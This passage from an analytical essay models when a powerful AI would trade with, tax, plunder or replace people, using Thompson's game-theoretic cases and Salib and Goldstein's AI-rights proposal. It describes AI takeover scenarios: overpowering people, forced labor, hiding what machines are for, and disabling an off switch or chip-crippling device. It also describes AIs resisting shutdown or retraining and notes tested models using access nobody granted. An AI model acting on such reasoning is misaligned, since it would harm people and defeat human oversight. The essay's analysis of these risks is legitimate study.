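As long as people can punish theft, the AI has a reason to buy. They could fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI gains 5 by buying the zinc and 8 by stealing it unpunished, but ends up 3 worse off if people recover the zinc and punish it. If people would lose 10 by ignoring the theft and only 4 by responding this way, they will respond, so the AI buys. If they would lose 12 by responding, they will ignore the theft, so the AI steals.

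Thompson says that people might sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. This is less comforting if the AI can plan ahead, because it could steal repeatedly while keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

An AI far stronger than any government could escape punishment altogether. Thompson therefore imagines a "market for theft," in which several such AIs each control a territory and can't rob each other. People who lose all their zinc can move to a territory where the local AI takes less. A patient AI takes only part of the zinc, so that people stay.

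Competition between AIs works much like competition between neighboring rulers, and Thompson recognizes that it fails if the AIs collude or people can't leave. People who leave can take their skills but not their mines. Competition also helps them only if other AIs want them to come. An AI whose machines already dig all its zinc, for example, has no reason to attract miners by taking less.

If a single AI controls everything, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson expects it to tax them as Olson's settled bandit did, provided it is patient enough. He thinks it would be patient because an AI that can restore itself from a backup has no natural lifespan. But if it expects a newer AI to displace it next year, it has the same reason to plunder as a king who expects a coup, however long it could otherwise last.

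Thompson suggests that the AI might even promise a fixed tax rate, or a fair hearing before it takes anyone's property, so that people produce more. People could rely on such a promise only as long as keeping it benefited the AI. He grants that the arrangement could amount to slavery, but argues that a patient AI would still give its slaves food, health care and education if this increased what it could get from them over time.

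His last case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because other AIs may soon take the same zinc. Like the villagers who traded with Leeson's caravans, people can keep almost nothing in stock and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI pays if it can wait for delivery. Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but by his own payoffs people do better here than under the AI that taxes them. If the AI pays, they do as well as in the case where they could punish theft, and if it ignores them, they at least keep what they produce.

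But zinc ore is already in the ground, so refusing to dig wouldn't protect it from an AI with its own mining machines. Thompson also assumes that the AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. That rules out forced labor, which King Leopold's agents imposed in the Congo.

Thompson argues that an AI would take everything only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted. But a sufficiently powerful AI could probably prevent people from punishing it or leaving, so his optimism depends mostly on the AI being far-sighted.

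Thompson's model also gives little support to the hope that a superintelligent AI would trade with people. Once people can't punish the AI, it takes part of what they have and pays nothing, except when it buys on credit. This result follows from Thompson's assumption that the AI would get more each year by robbing people who had mostly stopped producing than by paying the market price for their zinc.

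### An AI that can replace people

All four cases assume that people produce something the AI would be worse off without. In a footnote, Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, but he doesn't consider what happens if the AI can spend resources to make people unnecessary.

We can add that option to his model. Suppose the AI can spend K this year on machines that do people's work, and then earn R every year from next year on. R is what remains after the cost of running the machines, and it includes whatever the AI gains from land and energy that people used to use. The AI gives up the yearly tax, T, as soon as it starts. If d is again the value today of a sack of grain due next year, the two options are worth:

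- Taxing: T / (1 − d)
- Replacing: −K + dR / (1 − d)

Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that replacing people is better when:

dR − (1 − d)K > T

In the village that illustrated Olson's argument, the ruler could collect 6 sacks a year in tax. Suppose that replacing the villagers would use up 20 sacks this year and bring in 8 a year starting next year. Replacement is better for the ruler only if the discount factor d is above about 0.93. When d is 0.9, taxing is worth 60 sacks and replacement 52, but when d is 0.95, taxing is worth 120 and replacement 132.

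The same ruler would plunder the village if his d were below 0.5. So an impatient AI plunders the villagers, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but too much of it can remove that protection when the AI is able to replace them. If the AI could also seize the current harvest of 10 sacks when it replaced the villagers, a d of only about 0.89 would be enough to make replacing them worthwhile.

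These figures make replacement expensive and not very profitable. With the tax still at 6 sacks, other figures give:

| Cost of replacing people (K) | Yearly return afterward (R) | Replacement is better than taxing if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.52 |
| Any amount | 6 or less | Never |

A more capable AI would presumably design better machines and build them more cheaply, which would lower K and raise R. In the second-to-last row, only an AI with d between 0.5 and 0.52 would tax people. So Thompson's argument is strongest for an AI that is good at overpowering people but bad at doing their work, which is an odd combination for a superintelligence.

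Replacement doesn't have to harm people. If the machines ran in a desert that nobody else wanted, the AI could use them and go on taxing people, or leave people alone. People are in danger when the machines compete with them for land or energy. This is likely to happen eventually if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, because, unlike the strong people in the jungle model, it never has enough.

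People might also notice the machines being built, and they could strike while the AI still needed their work. The mamluks went further and killed Turanshah, but they had weapons. A strike would be less of a threat to an AI that could force people to work, and such an AI could also keep them from finding out what the machines were for.

Thompson mentions a different reason for restraint, which the economist Joshua Gans proposed in 2018. Gans argued that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control. Thompson sets this aside by assuming that his AI can control its helpers. If Gans is right, an AI that feared intelligent machines might even prefer human workers, who would be too weak to overthrow it, but it would have little reason to treat them well.

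Finally, Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for what people own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to pollute less, and points out that the worse the harm, the more reason they have to pay. But however strong their reason, they could pay the AI only if it wanted something they could offer.

### Letting AIs own property

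In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say they think the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, because the purpose of the rights is to protect people.

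They start from the fact that an AI is currently the property of a company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather have one whose goals overlap by 80%, so it has a reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. An AI that cares about its own goals has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

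| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on them.

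Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack doesn't help either, since an attack might leave no courts to enforce it.

People could instead give the AI a right not to be deleted, while still making it work mostly for them. In one version of the game, people then get 3,500 and an obedient AI gets 1,500. Neither side would gain by changing this, because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile, because if the two sides had only 3,999 to share instead of 5,000, no division would give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

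Salib and Goldstein think that small contracts would work better, because courts can enforce them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and sue if people didn't deliver the computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

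This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally mean only that more trades are needed, but that holds only if the parties are very patient. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year's trades at no less than about 80% of this year's. With one trade a week, the figure is about 97%. So the rights would do the most good where trade is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

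Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help by showing the AIs that people intend to cooperate. Judges, police officers and companies usually follow the law, so a law that protected an AI's property would give the AI a reason to believe people's promises.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The Israeli result is more relevant because Israel is the stronger side, but war harms Israelis too. Neither result shows how trade would affect a party that could win quickly and lose almost nothing.

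### When no court can punish the AI

An AI may not care about breaking a contract if no court can punish it. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this objection. Their proposal to grant rights is meant for moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which would still risk something by attacking. If an AI could reliably overpower everybody, they write, "we are dead either way," whether or not people grant it rights.

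They believe that an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true. It would need to win with almost no risk, and before people could destroy the things it wanted. To illustrate the losses from ordinary conflict, they imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

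The same calculation leaves people with much less if the AI is stronger. If it has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it can expect to end up with about 98% of them by fighting. It would then reject any deal that left people with more than about 2%. Buchanan's truce likewise offers little protection to a much weaker side.

One response is to make an AI lose more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. They expect this to hurt AIs more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other chips. An off switch that worked only some of the time could also deter an attack. Neither measure depends on the AI needing people. But the AI could stockpile chips, or find the device and disable it, before attacking.

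Salib and Goldstein also want to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could make them report how they use their computing power. They would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves. They worry that an AI might otherwise use its earnings to become so powerful that courts could no longer punish it.

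They still think that granting the rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their first game a moderately powerful AI attacks if it has no rights. This is the weakest step in their case. Granting rights would at least postpone a conflict that was already coming, but if people could have controlled the AI without doing so, they would have helped it become more dangerous and gained little in return.

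The proposal is thus most useful before an AI becomes superintelligent. After that, people would keep their property only if the AI let them. They would be like Hume's weaker creatures, who could own nothing because they could not resist.

Salib and Goldstein also admit that the rights would do little good once people had nothing to sell. An AI might buy people's land or minerals, but they can sell these only once, and afterward they would depend on their work. Like Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep this work valuable if AI is short of chips but not if it is short of energy. They suggest a powerful AI might overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI that can build fusion reactors may also be able to build enough chip factories to overcome a chip shortage, and then it would have less reason to hire anyone.

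Salib and Goldstein mention one kind of demand that might last longer, though they call it speculative. An AI trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain things, much as some people prefer a live concert to a recording. This preference would give people real leverage only if the AI wanted them to do these things willingly.

### How much does AI still need people?

Today's AI systems need people for nearly everything physical. Advanced chips depend on mines, chemical plants and specialized factories, and people still run all of these. Power grids need engineers and repair crews, and data centers need people to replace failed parts. Salib and Goldstein use this last job as an example of work an AI might hire people to do.

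They don't expect people to keep their general advantage in physical work for long. Their example of a task that people do far better is folding laundry, but the reports they cite on laundry-folding robots date from 2022 and 2024, so the example may already understate what robots can do.

The need for human researchers is easier to measure, because AI companies have begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research staff, found that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

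OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it estimated how often agents completed research tasks without any human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

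AI agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "humans are still central to AI development."

That is true for now, but the share of longer tasks that agents could complete alone nearly tripled in seven months. Still, according to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

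OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to limit further progress. In Emerson's terms, the people who can do that work may gain power for a while, because progress will depend on them. Other people are already becoming less necessary. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them, because the agents are good at solving these problems.

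The September report also gives some support to the view that computing power is scarce enough for AI to have better uses for it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work the report analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but researchers quickly made up for about 85% of the drop with work on other models. This shows that computing power is valuable to OpenAI, but not that an AI short of computing power would hire people to save it.

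People can still stop these systems too. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. So the present is closest to Thompson's first case, in which people can punish an AI if they are willing to accept losses themselves. But an AI that needs people's computers may still use them without asking, since models in tests sometimes use access that nobody gave them.

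All this is mainly evidence about K. To replace people, an AI would currently have to automate mines, factories and power grids as well as research, and no AI can do that. But no AI can yet overpower everyone either, so it matters which of the two abilities AI gains first.

If an AI could overpower people before it could replace them, it would need their work and could try to force them to do it. It might treat some of them decently, as Soviet prisons treated engineers, until machines could do their work. But the AI would need chip engineers and electricians much more than it needed most other people. It would have to keep the farmers who fed them, and perhaps their families, but it could do without billions of others. If it could replace people before it could overpower them, it would not need even the engineers by the time it could use force.
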